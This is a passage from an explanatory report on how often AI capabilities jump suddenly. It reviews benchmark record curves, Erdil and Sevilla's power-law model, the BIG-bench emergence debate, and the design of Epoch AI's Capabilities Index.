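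Ott and colleagues also argue that progress is rather unpredictable because gains on particular tasks usually show no clearly identifiable pattern. This does not quite follow, since benchmarks can differ greatly from one another even if progress on each is fairly regular. The largest of the three groups, with 43 per cent of the curves, looks most like steady growth.

Their view still has some support, since many curves did stay nearly flat and then rise. Ott and colleagues suggest a possible reason. Deep learning methods are flexible enough to move between fields, so researchers on one task can suddenly benefit from years of work on another. Convolutional neural networks, which had brought rapid progress in computer vision, later proved useful for classifying texts. Transformers, the type of network behind the rapid progress in language, were then applied to vision. A transfer like that could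 look sudden to someone watching only the vision benchmarks, though someone who followed both fields might have expected it.

Ott and colleagues think the bursts are probably due in part to the limitations of benchmarking, not only to real gains in ability. If researchers ignored a benchmark for three years and then took it up again, its curve would be flat and then rise steeply, even if methods had improved steadily. Missing records could have the same effect, and the team estimated that Papers With Code had only about a third of the papers that set records.

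They say their analyses are mainly meant to improve understanding of how people use benchmarks, and less to measure gains in AI capability. Many of the metrics are of doubtful quality, and very little research has examined what a given gain in score means outside the test. The 241 curves are therefore better evidence of how records accumulate on a website than of how often AI systems suddenly become more capable.

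## A statistical model of 1,552 record improvements on 435 benchmarks

Erdil and Sevilla (2023), in *Power-Law Trends in Speedrunning and Machine Learning*, used Papers With Code results to build a model that forecasts a typical size for the next record improvement on a benchmark and a range around it. The forecast can be used to calculate how unusual a large improvement is. Ott and colleagues had no such forecast to compare their bursts with. Erdil and Sevilla concluded that sudden large improvements are unlikely but that the data can't rule them out.

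### Why they began with video games

A speedrun is an attempt to finish a video game as fast as possible under rules the players have agreed on. Speedruns are better than AI benchmarks for finding a pattern in how records improve, because a popular game can have more than 50 records, while even the benchmarks with the most records have only about 15. Ege Erdil and Jaime Sevilla started with the 100 most popular games on speedrun.com, which tracks speedrun records, and selected the categories (one game under one set of rules) with at least 50 records by October 2022. This gave them 25 categories and 1,731 records.

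Sevilla had already tried to forecast speedrun records in *Analysis of World Records in Speedrunning* (2021). Extending the trend over time did no better than guessing that the record would not change. When he used each record's number (first, second, third and so on) instead of its date, the fit was much better and the forecasts beat that guess. He suspected that progress depends on how many attempts people make, and that dates are a poor measure of this.

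In the 2023 data, the improvements shrink as a power of the record's number:

typical step = A × t^β

Here t is the step number, A is the size of a typical first step, and β is negative, so later steps are smaller. Over the first 50 records in each category, β averages −0.934, so the typical step roughly halves each time t doubles. The first improvement typically cuts the record time by about 8 per cent, the tenth by 1 per cent and the forty-ninth by 0.2 per cent.

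Erdil and Sevilla then gave the model only the first ten records in each category and had it predict the size of the next 1,481 improvements. Its average error was 0.591 per cent, compared with 0.678 per cent for a moving average of past improvements and 0.768 per cent for a forecast of no improvement. But on a measure that gives more weight to large errors, the model's lead over the moving average could easily have been due to chance.

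They also considered a simple theory in which people keep trying and occasionally get lucky. If the current record is in the top 10 per cent of all possible attempts, it takes about ten tries to beat it. The new record will be somewhere around the top 5 per cent, so the next one takes about 20. At a constant rate of attempts, the wait between records should grow by a factor of about 2.7 each time. In both the speedruns and the AI benchmarks, the gaps instead stay about the same or lengthen slowly, so either the number of attempts rises very quickly or people are doing something better than repeated random tries.

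It is debatable how much we can learn about technology from speedruns. One reader of Sevilla's 2021 post pointed out that in many games the best time is less than three times as fast as the first one, while technologies have improved by several orders of magnitude. *On the Records* (2017), by a group at the Santa Fe Institute, compared record curves from several domains and found that sports and games improve the slowest, while technology improves much faster and tends to speed up. However, Erdil and Sevilla borrowed only the form of the speedrun model and estimated its numbers again for AI.

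### From race times to error rates

For the AI data, Erdil and Sevilla collected results from Papers With Code up to November 2021 and kept only metrics with a fixed range from 0 to 100 per cent, such as accuracy or error rate. Game scores like those in the EFF's Atari tables would not qualify. The dataset has 1,552 record improvements on 435 benchmarks. They write that they included benchmarks with eight or more records, but this can't be right as it stands, because each benchmark would then have at least seven improvements, and the average is only 3.6.

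The model was fitted to the 254 benchmarks with at least four records, and the last step of each was held back for testing. That left 967 steps. The benchmark with the longest history had 13 steps, 12 of which were used for fitting.

Cutting an error rate from 20 per cent to 10 halves the number of mistakes, as does cutting it from 2 per cent to 1, but the first is a fall of ten points and the second a fall of only one. The model therefore measures steps in *log-odds*, the natural logarithm of the number of wrong answers divided by the number of right ones. An error rate of 20 per cent has odds of 20 to 80, or 0.25, and log-odds of −1.39. On this scale, the two falls are nearly the same size, 0.81 and 0.70. The scale has no lower limit, so a benchmark close to a perfect score can still show large steps.

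The model is then

log(L_t − L_{t+1}) = α + β·log(t) + noise

L_t is the log-odds of an error at the t-th record, so the left side is the logarithm of the t-th step. α sets the size of the first step, and β sets how fast the steps shrink. The noise is drawn separately for each step from a bell curve. Because it is added to a logarithm, it multiplies the size of the step, so a step three times the typical size is as likely as one a third the typical size.

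Three or four steps per benchmark are too few to estimate α and β separately for each one, but some benchmarks improve in bigger steps than others, so treating them all as identical would be wrong too. A *random effects* model is a compromise. It assumes that each benchmark has its own α but that these values cluster around a common average. A benchmark's estimate stays close to the average if it has few steps and can be further away if it has many. Erdil and Sevilla at first let β vary too, but found that a single β for all benchmarks predicted just as well.

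### What the fit implies

The average α is −1.545, so a typical first step is 0.213 in log-odds. The average β is −0.573, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.686 to −0.460. Each doubling of the step number therefore makes the typical step about a third smaller, a much gentler decline than in speedruns.

The noise has a variance of 1.1615, which gives a standard deviation of about 1.08. On a bell curve, about 2 per cent of values are more than two standard deviations above the middle. Because the model works with natural logarithms, this means that it expects about 2 per cent of steps to be more than 8.6 times the typical size. The table applies the model to an invented benchmark that starts with an error rate of 20 per cent and has had only typical steps so far.

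| Step | Typical size (log-odds) | Error before | After a typical step | After a step 8.6 times as large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0.213 | 20.0% | 16.8% | 3.8% |
| 2nd | 0.143 | 16.8% | 14.9% | 5.5% |
| 5th | 0.085 | 12.4% | 11.5% | 6.4% |
| 10th | 0.057 | 9.0% | 8.6% | 5.7% |

The first large step is clearly a jump, because it removes four-fifths of the errors at once. The tenth lowers the error rate by 3.3 points, about as much as the typical first step did, and stands out only because steps on this benchmark had become so small.

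If 2 per cent of steps are this large, the whole dataset should contain about 35 of them. A benchmark with five steps would have an 11 per cent chance of at least one, and a benchmark with twelve would have a 24 per cent chance. Across many steps with the same typical size, the largest 2 per cent or so account for about 18 per cent of the total progress. These large steps also raise the average step to about 1.8 times the typical one, so real benchmarks should improve faster than they would if every step were the typical size shown in the table.

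### Once in fifty

Erdil and Sevilla do a similar calculation in round numbers, with a standard deviation of 1 and a β of about −0.5. If a benchmark's first improvement is one unit of log-odds, they find that it would take about 55 improvements before the chance of another one-unit step fell below 2 per cent. By then the typical step would have shrunk to 0.135 units. No benchmark in their data came close to 55 improvements. With the fitted values, even a thirteenth step has a 9 per cent chance of being at least as large as the typical first one.

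The paper concludes that improvements ten times larger than those of the recent past should happen about once in 50 steps. Epoch AI's summary, *Power Laws in Speedrunning and Machine Learning*, gives the same figure. This is a reasonable rough estimate, but the 2 per cent in the paper's example is the probability of a step 7.4 times the typical size. The probability of a tenfold step depends on what one compares it with.

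| A step ten times as large as … | Chance under the fitted model |
|---|---|
| the typical step for that benchmark at that point | 1.6%, or 1 in 61 |
| the typical step across all benchmarks at that point | 2.4%, or 1 in 41 |
| the step just before it (tenth step against ninth) | 6%, or 1 in 17 |

The last chance is the highest because the previous step is also random and may have been unusually small. Someone who compares each step on a benchmark with the previous one will see tenfold leaps more than three times as often as someone who compares it with the benchmark's typical step.

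The conclusion also depends on the bell curve being right at its edges, where there is little data. Erdil and Sevilla checked this and found that roughly 2 per cent of the model's errors were a factor of 7.4 or more, as they expected with a standard deviation of 1. The fitted value of 1.08 would give about 3 per cent, so there is no sign that very large steps are more common than the model implies. But 2 per cent is only about 19 of the 967 steps, and five of the 254 steps they held back. Samples that small provide almost no evidence about steps 50 or 100 times the typical size, which matter most in the debate about abrupt AI progress.

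Very small steps also affect the estimate. On a logarithmic scale, a step a tenth of the typical size adds as much to the variance as a step ten times the typical size. If many researchers publish gains of a tenth of a point, the measured spread grows, and the model assigns a higher probability to large steps even though none have occurred.

### A test with an easy opponent

The model had to predict the last step on each of the 254 benchmarks, which it had not seen.

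| Forecast | Average error | Error with more weight on large misses |
|---|---|---|
| No improvement | 16.9% | 24.04% |
| Steps shrink exponentially | 10.8% | 17.3% |
| Steps shrink as a power of t | 10.61% | 16.93% |

The power-law model's average error is 37 per cent lower than that of a forecast of no improvement, a difference far too large to be chance. But that forecast is very easy to beat here, because every step in the test is a new record and predicting no improvement is therefore always wrong. Even a fixed guess of a modest gain would probably do better. Erdil and Sevilla also compared the model with a moving average, a tougher baseline, on the speedrun data. They did not do so for AI because they found it hard to construct a good moving average for benchmarks with so few records.

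The test shows that the model is useful for predicting typical steps. The test is less informative about jumps, because a model could predict most steps well and still be badly wrong about how often rare jumps occur.

### What a dozen steps cannot settle

The second and third rows of that table are almost the same. In the exponential version, each step is smaller than the last by a constant fraction, while in the power-law version that fraction gets smaller with each step. Over four or five steps the two curves look alike. Erdil and Sevilla say they can be confident that returns diminish, but not that the decline follows a power law.

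This matters for their other conclusion, that AI benchmarks were far from saturation. If β is below −1, the steps shrink so quickly that their sum has a limit, and the record can never get past a certain point. Otherwise, the sum keeps growing, and the error rate can fall towards zero. Erdil and Sevilla estimated β at −0.573, well above −1, so they saw no sign of a floor on the error rate. However, their data can't rule out exponential shrinking, in which case the sum always has a limit.

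The speedruns are another reason for caution, because their early records were a poor guide to the long run and the AI benchmarks have only early records. When Erdil and Sevilla used only the first ten records in each speedrun category, β was −1.297, which implies a firm limit on how fast anyone can finish the game. With 50 records it was −0.934, which implies no such limit. At the fitted rate, a benchmark would need about 30 records to get from 20 per cent error to 1 per cent, more than twice as many as any benchmark in the dataset has.

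Erdil and Sevilla themselves suspected that most benchmarks have a level of error that no system can get below, and that progress would have to slow as systems approached it. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* describes rapid saturation, so applying the 2023 reading to current benchmarks would be a mistake, though it may have been right about those of 2021.

The model also leaves out sudden changes of pace, such as the shifts from slow to faster progress in a few of the speedruns. Sevilla's 2021 post described how a discovery could set off a series of improvements. Erdil and Sevilla noticed these shifts but had too few to model, since no category seemed to have more than one. The model treats noise as independent from step to step, so it predicts an ordinary step after a large one. Two steps in a row that are each 8.6 times the typical size should then happen about once in 1,900 pairs. If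 large steps tend to come in groups, as Grace's history of technology hinted, such pairs will be more common, and the model will underestimate how far a benchmark can move in a short time.

Like relative improvement, the model ignores dates. If ten moderate records arrived within a month, none would count as unusually large under the model, even if together they amounted to years of progress at the old rate. For the speedruns, Erdil and Sevilla added a second model for the time between records and could then forecast eight weeks ahead with an error of 3.17 per cent, compared with 3.99 per cent for a forecast of no change. They did not add a second model for the AI benchmarks.

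### Later work on longer or broader series

No published study appears to have refitted the model to results after 2021, but several later projects bear on its assumptions.

Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) reintroduced dates as a predictor in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*. They tested six ways of predicting benchmark scores with data on 38 language models. The best method predicts a model's general ability from its release date, then uses that ability to predict its score. For the leading models, its typical error was about 8 percentage points, compared with 12.5 for predicting the score directly from the date. The measure of general ability combines scores from several benchmarks, so the method can draw on other benchmarks when one has little data. It relies on general ability rising in a straight line over time, which fitted their data well. In Erdil and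 Sevilla's model, record improvements get smaller, which would imply a slowdown unless records came more and more often.

Steps on different benchmarks can also be related, as the EFF's Atari results were. Douglas and Verstyuk (2025), in *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, combined 8,858 pairs of tasks and datasets into a single index, somewhat like a stock market index. It rises when a record improves and also when a new benchmark appears. One of the increases they single out includes improvements on 43 pairs, among them a test of English–German translation. Erdil and Sevilla treat every step as a separate draw, so large simultaneous steps on many benchmarks would be extremely unlikely in their model. Douglas and Verstyuk's index grew at a roughly constant exponential rate over long periods, doubling every two and a half to three years. Single benchmarks could still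 have jumped often, because averaging smooths out the jumps.

The NanoGPT speedrun provides a much longer series of AI records, which is the best test of whether steps shrink. Participants compete to train a small language model to a fixed level of performance as quickly as possible on the same hardware. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, counted 77 records between May 2024 and March 2026. Training time fell from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speed-up, or about 4.4 per cent less time with each record on average. Some steps were much larger, such as the twelfth record, which adopted a newly released software tool and brought a 30 per cent speed-up.

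With a β of −0.573, the typical improvement should shrink by more than half between record 19 and record 76. METR (2026) later found that the average proportional improvement had stayed steady since record 19. Rising effort could explain this, but interviews with two leading contributors and some very speculative estimates by a language model suggested that the work behind each record had also been fairly stable. METR found this somewhat surprising, because one would expect later improvements to take more work.

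NanoGPT is one competition, and it measures training time instead of test scores, so it can't overturn a pattern seen across 254 benchmarks. But it suggests that the decline in step size Erdil and Sevilla found over the first dozen steps doesn't have to continue. If steps stop shrinking, a late step of a given size is less unusual than their model implies.

*Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* examines a second version of the competition, which uses a larger model. The vast majority of records in this version improved on the previous one by a modest factor, but most of the total gain came in essentially a single step, when contributors scaled up the innovations from the smaller version. That step would have been almost impossible to predict from the larger version's records alone, though the methods behind it were already public.

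## BIG-bench: counting jumps as models grow larger

The counts so far follow records over time. BIG-bench (the Beyond the Imitation Game Benchmark) allows comparisons between language models of different sizes. Here a jump is a sudden rise in score from one model size to the next, regardless of when the models came out. Size usually means the number of parameters (the values a model learns in training) or the amount of computing used to train the model.

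Srivastava and colleagues published BIG-bench in 2022. About 450 researchers contributed to its 204 tasks, and on most of these, scores improved smoothly with model size, according to Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?* On about 5 per cent of the tasks, or roughly ten, performance jumped at some threshold size, which the researchers called "breakthroughs". Quanta Magazine's *The Unpredictable Abilities Emerging From Large AI Models* (2023) gives examples such as three-digit addition, unscrambling the letters of a word, reading the International Phonetic Alphabet and finding an English equivalent for a Swahili proverb.

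### Linearity and breakthroughness

The BIG-bench researchers used two measures to describe the shape of a curve. Both start from the total gain G, the highest score minus the lowest, with a minus sign if the lowest score came from a larger model than the highest. They then divide G by a typical step between neighbouring model sizes:

linearity = G / √(mean of the squared steps)

breakthroughness = G / √(median of the squared steps)

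One huge step raises the mean a lot but hardly affects the median. A curve with a single huge step therefore has low linearity and high breakthroughness. If all the steps are equal, both measures equal the number of steps. The table shows both measures for invented scores on a multiple-choice test where guessing gets 25 per cent.

| Scores, smallest to largest model | Linearity | Breakthroughness |
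|---|---|---|
| 25, 33, 41, 49, 57, 65 | 5.0 | 5 |
| 25, 25.1, 25, 25.1, 25, 65 | 2.2 | 400 |
| 25, 27, 25, 27, 25, 65 | 2.2 | 20 |
| 25, 25.01, 25, 25.01, 25, 26 | 2.2 | 100 |

The second and third series both jump 40 points, but breakthroughness is 20 times higher in the second because its small models' scores vary less. The last series gains only one point, yet its breakthroughness is higher than the third's. Breakthroughness is therefore good for finding oddly shaped curves, but a high value does not mean that the gain was large.

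Breakthroughness can also be low for a jump that most people would call sudden. If four models score 5, 10, 20 and 90 per cent, the last step is 70 points, but breakthroughness is only 8.5, compared with 100 for the series that gained a single point.

### A catalogue of emergent abilities

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) sorted the BIG-bench tasks by eye. They called an ability *emergent* if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. On a graph, performance stays near random until models reach a certain size, then rises well above random. Two of the researchers went through all 210 tasks in their copy of the collection and agreed on every task they labelled emergent.

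| How scores change with size | Tasks | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Emergent | 67 | 32% |
| Smoothly increasing | 58 | 28% |
| Flat (no model beats chance) | 45 | 21% |
| Other (noisy, unrelated to size, worse with size, etc.) | 40 | 19% |

So the same collection gives 5 per cent in one count and 32 per cent in the other. The choice of models explains some of the gap. Of the 67 emergent tasks, 42 first rose above chance with one of Google's PaLM models, and the other 25 did so with OpenAI's GPT-3 or Google's LaMDA. Without the 42 PaLM tasks, the share would be 12 per cent. The definition of emergence is also fairly loose, since a task can qualify without a large jump. The labels for individual tasks are uncertain too. Wei and colleagues list a task about the periodic table as smoothly increasing, while a later critique, discussed below, presents it as a published example of emergence.

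The gaps between model sizes also make sudden jumps harder to identify. PaLM came in three sizes, and 25 of the 67 tasks emerged only with the largest, which took almost nine times as much computing to train as the middle one. Nobody knows how performance changes between those two sizes, so a steady climb would look the same as a sudden jump.

Wei's *137 emergent abilities of large language models* adds to the 67 BIG-bench tasks 51 of the 57 subjects in MMLU (a multiple-choice exam covering fields from law to virology), seven single tasks from other papers and 12 methods of prompting or training that help only large models. For 44 of the MMLU subjects, the first model to beat chance was DeepMind's Chinchilla with 70 billion parameters. The next size down had 7 billion and used about a 66th of the computing. The 51 subjects share one format, so a model that learns to answer multiple-choice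 questions properly could add dozens of entries at once, much as one algorithm could set records on dozens of Atari games in the EFF's tables.

### When only a perfect answer counts

Many BIG-bench tasks give no credit for an answer that is nearly right. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), argue that this kind of scoring creates most of the jumps. A language model writes its answer in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If it gets each token right with probability p, and errors are independent, the chance of getting all L tokens right is

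exact-match accuracy ≈ p^L

The table shows this for a ten-token answer, with p rising by the same amount for each larger model.

| Accuracy per token | Average number of wrong tokens | Chance that all ten are right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.62 | 3.8 | 0.01 |
| 0.68 | 3.2 | 0.02 |
| 0.74 | 2.6 | 0.05 |
| 0.80 | 2.0 | 0.11 |
| 0.86 | 1.4 | 0.22 |
| 0.92 | 0.8 | 0.43 |
| 0.98 | 0.2 | 0.82 |

As accuracy per token rises evenly from 0.80 to 0.98, the chance of a perfect answer rises from 0.11 to 0.82. In the full table, the last increase in that chance is about 30 times the first, although the model did not change suddenly. The curve is still closer to a gradual rise than a jump, and its breakthroughness is only about 9, compared with 6 for accuracy per token. This calculation is only an approximation because real errors are not independent, as Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge.

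A small test can make the bend in a performance curve look sharper. A model with a 1 per cent chance of getting each question exactly right will score zero on a 50-question test about 60 per cent of the time. Several small models may therefore appear unable to do something they can do occasionally. One of the emergent tasks in Wei and colleagues' catalogue, on logical arguments, has only 32 questions.

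Scoring is even more abrupt for multiple-choice questions, where the model gets the point if it gives the right option a higher probability than any other. That probability can keep rising without changing the score until a tiny further increase earns the full point.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested the idea by having GPT-3 models multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit ones. Under all-or-nothing scoring, accuracy on answers of four or five digits rose sharply as the models grew. When they instead counted the token changes needed to correct each answer, the same outputs showed steady improvement. They also generated more test questions and found that even the smallest models did better than chance under all-or-nothing scoring.

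At most five of BIG-bench's 39 preferred scoring rules ever showed a possible jump, as judged by breakthroughness. More than 92 per cent of the emergent abilities that Wei had labelled by hand appeared under just two rules, exact match and multiple-choice grading. LaMDA's jumps under multiple-choice grading disappeared when the researchers switched to the Brier score, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the correct answer.

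The 92 per cent figure does not by itself show that the two scoring rules cause the jumps. If BIG-bench used these rules for most of its tasks, most jumps would appear under them even if the rules had no effect. The LaMDA comparison is better evidence because it changes only the scoring and keeps the task and model the same. The remaining 8 per cent of jumps were found under other scoring rules, but nobody has shown that all of these would still appear under a smoother one.

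Some jumps may be due to chance. Schaeffer and colleagues count at least 220 tasks in BIG-bench, about 40 scoring rules and about 10 model families. They put the number of combinations at around a million, though these figures multiply to 88,000. Anyone who searches even 88,000 curves should expect to find some odd ones.

Schaeffer and colleagues do not claim that language models can't have emergent abilities, only that some reported ones look like products of the analysis.

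### Jumps that may survive a smoother score

Wei and colleagues had already considered the scoring rule in 2022. On six emergent tasks, they found that LaMDA's cross-entropy loss, which measures how little probability a model gives to the correct answer, improved while the usual score stayed near chance. This supports the idea that the score hid some progress. But on three tasks where the model had to write an answer, the jump remained under every scoring rule BIG-bench provided, including those that give partial credit. They concluded that all-or-nothing scoring was at best an incomplete explanation.

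Some later evidence supports this. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tested models saved at different stages of training on MMLU and C-Eval, another multiple-choice exam. Performance began to climb once the models' general loss on text fell below a certain level, and this threshold remained when performance was measured with the Brier score. *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales* (2022) examined 12 BIG-bench tasks that follow a linear pattern and six that follow a breakthrough pattern. Accuracy on the 12 rose gradually, while results on the six improved steeply once models became good enough at predicting ordinary text. Both studies plot scores against how well a model predicts text instead of how large it is, which may partly explain why they disagree with Schaeffer and colleagues.

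A third argument comes from the structure of the models, which are transformers and process text in a series of layers. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval problem that a transformer can solve at a given difficulty only if it has enough layers. Changing the scoring method would not remove that kind of threshold. However, this is a specially designed problem, and it doesn't show how many BIG-bench tasks work the same way.

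Other critics accept the calculations but question the conclusions drawn from them. According to Quanta Magazine, Wei replied that only the right answer matters for abilities like arithmetic. An accountant has little use for a sum with nine of its ten digits correct. Alex Tamkin, a researcher at Anthropic, thought that some jumps remained even with continuous scores or single-step answers. Tianshi Li, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, objected that Schaeffer and colleagues do not explain how to predict which scores will rise abruptly or when, so she still considers the abilities unpredictable.

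Wei's point and the explanation by Schaeffer and colleagues can both be right. A company that needs perfect answers will see its model go from useless to useful over a narrow range of sizes, but a forecaster who tracks accuracy per token might still predict the change.

### Luck in training

The models in this dispute date from 2022 or earlier, so we can learn little about what AI can do now from the tasks that were "flat" then. But *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the suddenness of AI abilities as contested.

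Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, offer an explanation that partly supports each side. Researchers usually train one model of each size because training is expensive. Zhao and colleagues trained small transformers on addition 200 times at each size, changing only the random seed, which sets the model's starting values and the order of its training data. At many sizes the results fell into two clusters: some models could add longer numbers than they had seen in training, and others failed badly. As the models got larger, the share that succeeded mostly grew gradually. A researcher who trained one model per size could see a failure at one size and a success at the next, and report a jump even though the chance of success had barely changed.

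On a similar counting task, one seed produced a curve with high breakthroughness and another a nearly straight one. The clusters also remained under a continuous measure of error, so all-or-nothing scoring can't have been the only cause. The odds of success changed abruptly once, between two layers, where the addition models failed, and three, where some succeeded. Most individual models broke through only at larger sizes.

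Zhao and colleagues found something similar in Qwen2.5, a family of real language models. They reset the last layer 80 times and retrained each copy on a mixture of news and MMLU questions. When MMLU questions made up 10 per cent of the mixture, some copies with 0.5 billion parameters scored near zero, while the rest scored at or above the 25 per cent expected from guessing. The copies with 1.5 billion parameters all scored around that level or higher. Much of this jump comes from learning to answer in the right format. The experiment also only imitates training from scratch, so it is unclear how often this kind of luck affects the largest models.

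*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends that researchers do more than use a continuous score before claiming a jump. They should also separate easy questions from hard ones, vary the wording of the prompt, remove worked examples from it, and look for signs inside the model that change before the score does. The prompt can matter a lot. In one BIG-bench task, models have to name the film that a row of emojis represents, and their performance rose more gradually when they could choose from a list.

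### Size and date

All-or-nothing scoring distorts record curves in the same way. If a benchmark requires exact answers, steady progress in the underlying skill can look like years of stagnation followed by a burst, one of the three shapes that Ott and colleagues found in Papers With Code. The log-odds scale that Erdil and Sevilla used removes much of this distortion. In the table above, the log-odds of a perfect answer rise by 0.84 to 0.99 at each of the first five steps and by 1.76 at the last, so the last step is about twice as large as the others instead of many times larger.

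The frequency of jumps across model sizes can't be used to infer their frequency over time, because model size need not increase steadily from one release to the next. If developers move straight from a small model to one that uses 60 times as much computing, scores will jump over time even if they rise smoothly with size. Releasing many models of intermediate size can make a steep relation look gradual. Smaller models also gain abilities as methods improve. Wei and colleagues list 14 BIG-bench tasks on which PaLM with 62 billion parameters beat chance, while GPT-3 with 175 billion and LaMDA with 137 billion did not. They suggest better training data as one possible reason.

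A jump in performance as models grow larger may not appear on a curve of record scores, because that curve covers every system people have tried. A general language model can go from guessing to fair performance and still score below an older program built for that one task. A model can also set a record without a jump. GPT-3 set a record on TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, and PaLM set records on three arithmetic benchmarks, but Wei and colleagues do not consider these results necessarily emergent, because scores had risen smoothly and predictably with model size.

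## Epoch AI's benchmark collection and its single capability scale

The BIG-bench studies compared models by size. Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, has collected benchmark results that researchers can again arrange by date, and it uses them to estimate one overall capability score for each model. If that score is sound, researchers can look for jumps in general capability instead of searching hundreds of short record curves.

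### What the Benchmarking Hub holds

Epoch AI (2024) launched its AI Benchmarking Hub on 27 November 2024 with two benchmarks. GPQA Diamond is a set of PhD-level multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics, and MATH Level 5 contains the hardest problems from a collection of school mathematics competition problems. An early version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), the single score that Epoch calculates from the Hub's data, used 1,123 results from 147 models on 39 benchmarks. By September 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*, the index drew on 59 benchmarks and covered 264 models.

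| Source of the scores | Benchmarks | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch's own tests | 13 | GPQA Diamond, FrontierMath, SWE-bench Verified |
| Outside leaderboards | 32 | ARC-AGI-1, GeoBench, WeirdML |
| Reports by model developers | 14 | MMLU, GSM8K, BIG-Bench Hard |

Some of the 59 are versions of the same test. FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, accounts for four of the 59 because Epoch lists the old and corrected versions of two parts separately.

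Epoch runs the models itself on its 13 internal benchmarks under consistent settings, whereas Papers With Code relied on the scores that researchers reported for their own systems. On GPQA Diamond, Epoch usually runs each model 16 times. Since an overhaul described in Epoch AI's *A more systematic and transparent AI benchmarking hub* (2025), it has stored the prompt, answer and score for every question. It also tests older and weaker models, so a benchmark's results can include models released before the benchmark existed. For example, the Hub has a score for GPT-4, released in March 2023, on OTIS Mock AIME, a set of competition mathematics problems from December 2024.

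Differences in how models are tested can change scores by as much as a sudden jump in performance would. Anthropic reported a score of 65 per cent on GPQA Diamond for the October 2024 version of its model Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Epoch AI got an average of 55 per cent over 16 runs, with a margin of 3 points, and thinks the difference is due to settings. A curve of record scores that mixed developers' results with Epoch AI's could therefore show a ten-point step when the models had not improved. A few weak models scored 13 to 15 per cent, below the 25 per cent expected from guessing, because they didn't put their answers in the required format, and they could have gained ten points just by learning it.

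Epoch knows much less about how outsiders ran their tests than about its own. It also acknowledges that developers may report only their flattering results, and it uses its own tests and independent leaderboards to reduce that bias.

### How the scale works

Saturation hides the differences between very good models, and a hard benchmark can hide the differences between weak ones, which may all score zero. According to Epoch AI, benchmarks usually saturate in one to three years, which is too short to show whether progress has sped up over a longer period. Combining results from many benchmarks on a single scale makes it possible to measure progress over that longer period.

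The method comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, by Anson Ho and colleagues at Epoch and two researchers at Google DeepMind. Google DeepMind funded the paper, which ranks the company's Gemini models alongside competitors' models. Rohin Shah, one of the two DeepMind researchers, took part in the EfficientZero debate described earlier. Epoch AI's *Overview* describes the ECI itself as an independent product to which Epoch has full rights, and the code is public.

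The method resembles item response theory, which educational testers use to compare students who took different exams. It assumes that

expected score = σ(α × (C − D)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x)

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's slope. The function σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50 per cent, and the slope determines how quickly the score changes with capability around that point. The slope reflects how much the questions vary in difficulty. If they are all about equally hard, a model that can answer one of them needs only a little more capability to answer most of them, so the slope is steep.

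In the paper, a program starts with every capability and difficulty at zero and every slope at one. It then adjusts them all together to minimize the squared differences between predicted and actual scores, with a small penalty for extreme values. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. They didn't give the program release dates or computing power, so any trend over time comes from the scores.

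The scores alone do not determine the scale. Adding 10 to every capability and difficulty leaves the predictions unchanged, as does doubling them all and halving the slopes. The paper sets the scale by giving one benchmark, WinoGrande, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. The ECI instead uses two models, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

As its *Methodology* describes, Epoch has also switched to a Bayesian method for fitting the ECI. The method gives a range of plausible values for each model, and Epoch reports their average with a 90 per cent interval. The two reference models have no interval because their values are fixed, so every other model's interval describes its position relative to them.

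Before fitting, Epoch rescales scores so that random guessing counts as zero. If a known share of a benchmark's questions is faulty, Epoch also rescales scores so that the highest possible score counts as 100 per cent. It puts the error rate in the main part of the old FrontierMath at 43 per cent, so a score of 27 per cent there would count as about 47 per cent.

Epoch fits all models and benchmarks together, so new results can change the scores of old models. OpenAI's o3 had an ECI of about 144 in an early release and 147 in a later one. That difference equals roughly ten weeks of progress at the recent pace of about 14 points a year, though some of it may come from changes in method. A count of small steps in the index therefore needs scores from a single release.

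### An example with three models and two tests

Suppose model A has taken only an easy test, model C only a hard one, and model B both.

| Model | Easy test | Hard test |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | – |
| B | 90% | 20% |
| C | – | 60% |

The arithmetic is simple if both tests have a slope of 1 and the easy test has a difficulty of 0. A model's capability is then its log-odds of a right answer on the easy test, which is ln(60/40) = 0.4 for A and ln(90/10) = 2.2 for B. On the hard test, B's log-odds are ln(20/80) = −1.4, so that test's difficulty is 2.2 + 1.4 = 3.6. C's log-odds on the hard test are 0.4, so its capability is 3.6 + 0.4 = 4.0.

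A and C have no test in common, but they can be compared because B took both tests. B is 1.8 above A, and C is 1.8 above B, even though the first gain was 30 points on one test and the second 40 points on the other. If A and C were the reference models, set at 130 and 150, B would be at 140. The formula also predicts the two missing scores, 4 per cent for A on the hard test and 98 per cent for C on the easy one.

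This depends on the assumption about slopes, which four scores are too few to check. If the hard test had a slope of 2, C's lead over B would be only 0.9. Testing A on the hard test would help check the slope, since A's expected score is 4 per cent with a slope of 1 and 0.7 per cent with a slope of 2. The method therefore needs models with informative scores on several benchmarks, and Epoch includes a model in the ECI only if at least four of its rescaled scores are between 10 and 90 per cent.

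New, very hard benchmarks are difficult to place on the scale for a similar reason. Most models score near zero on them, where the curve is almost flat. Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates how hard these benchmarks are.

### Steady progress can look like a jump

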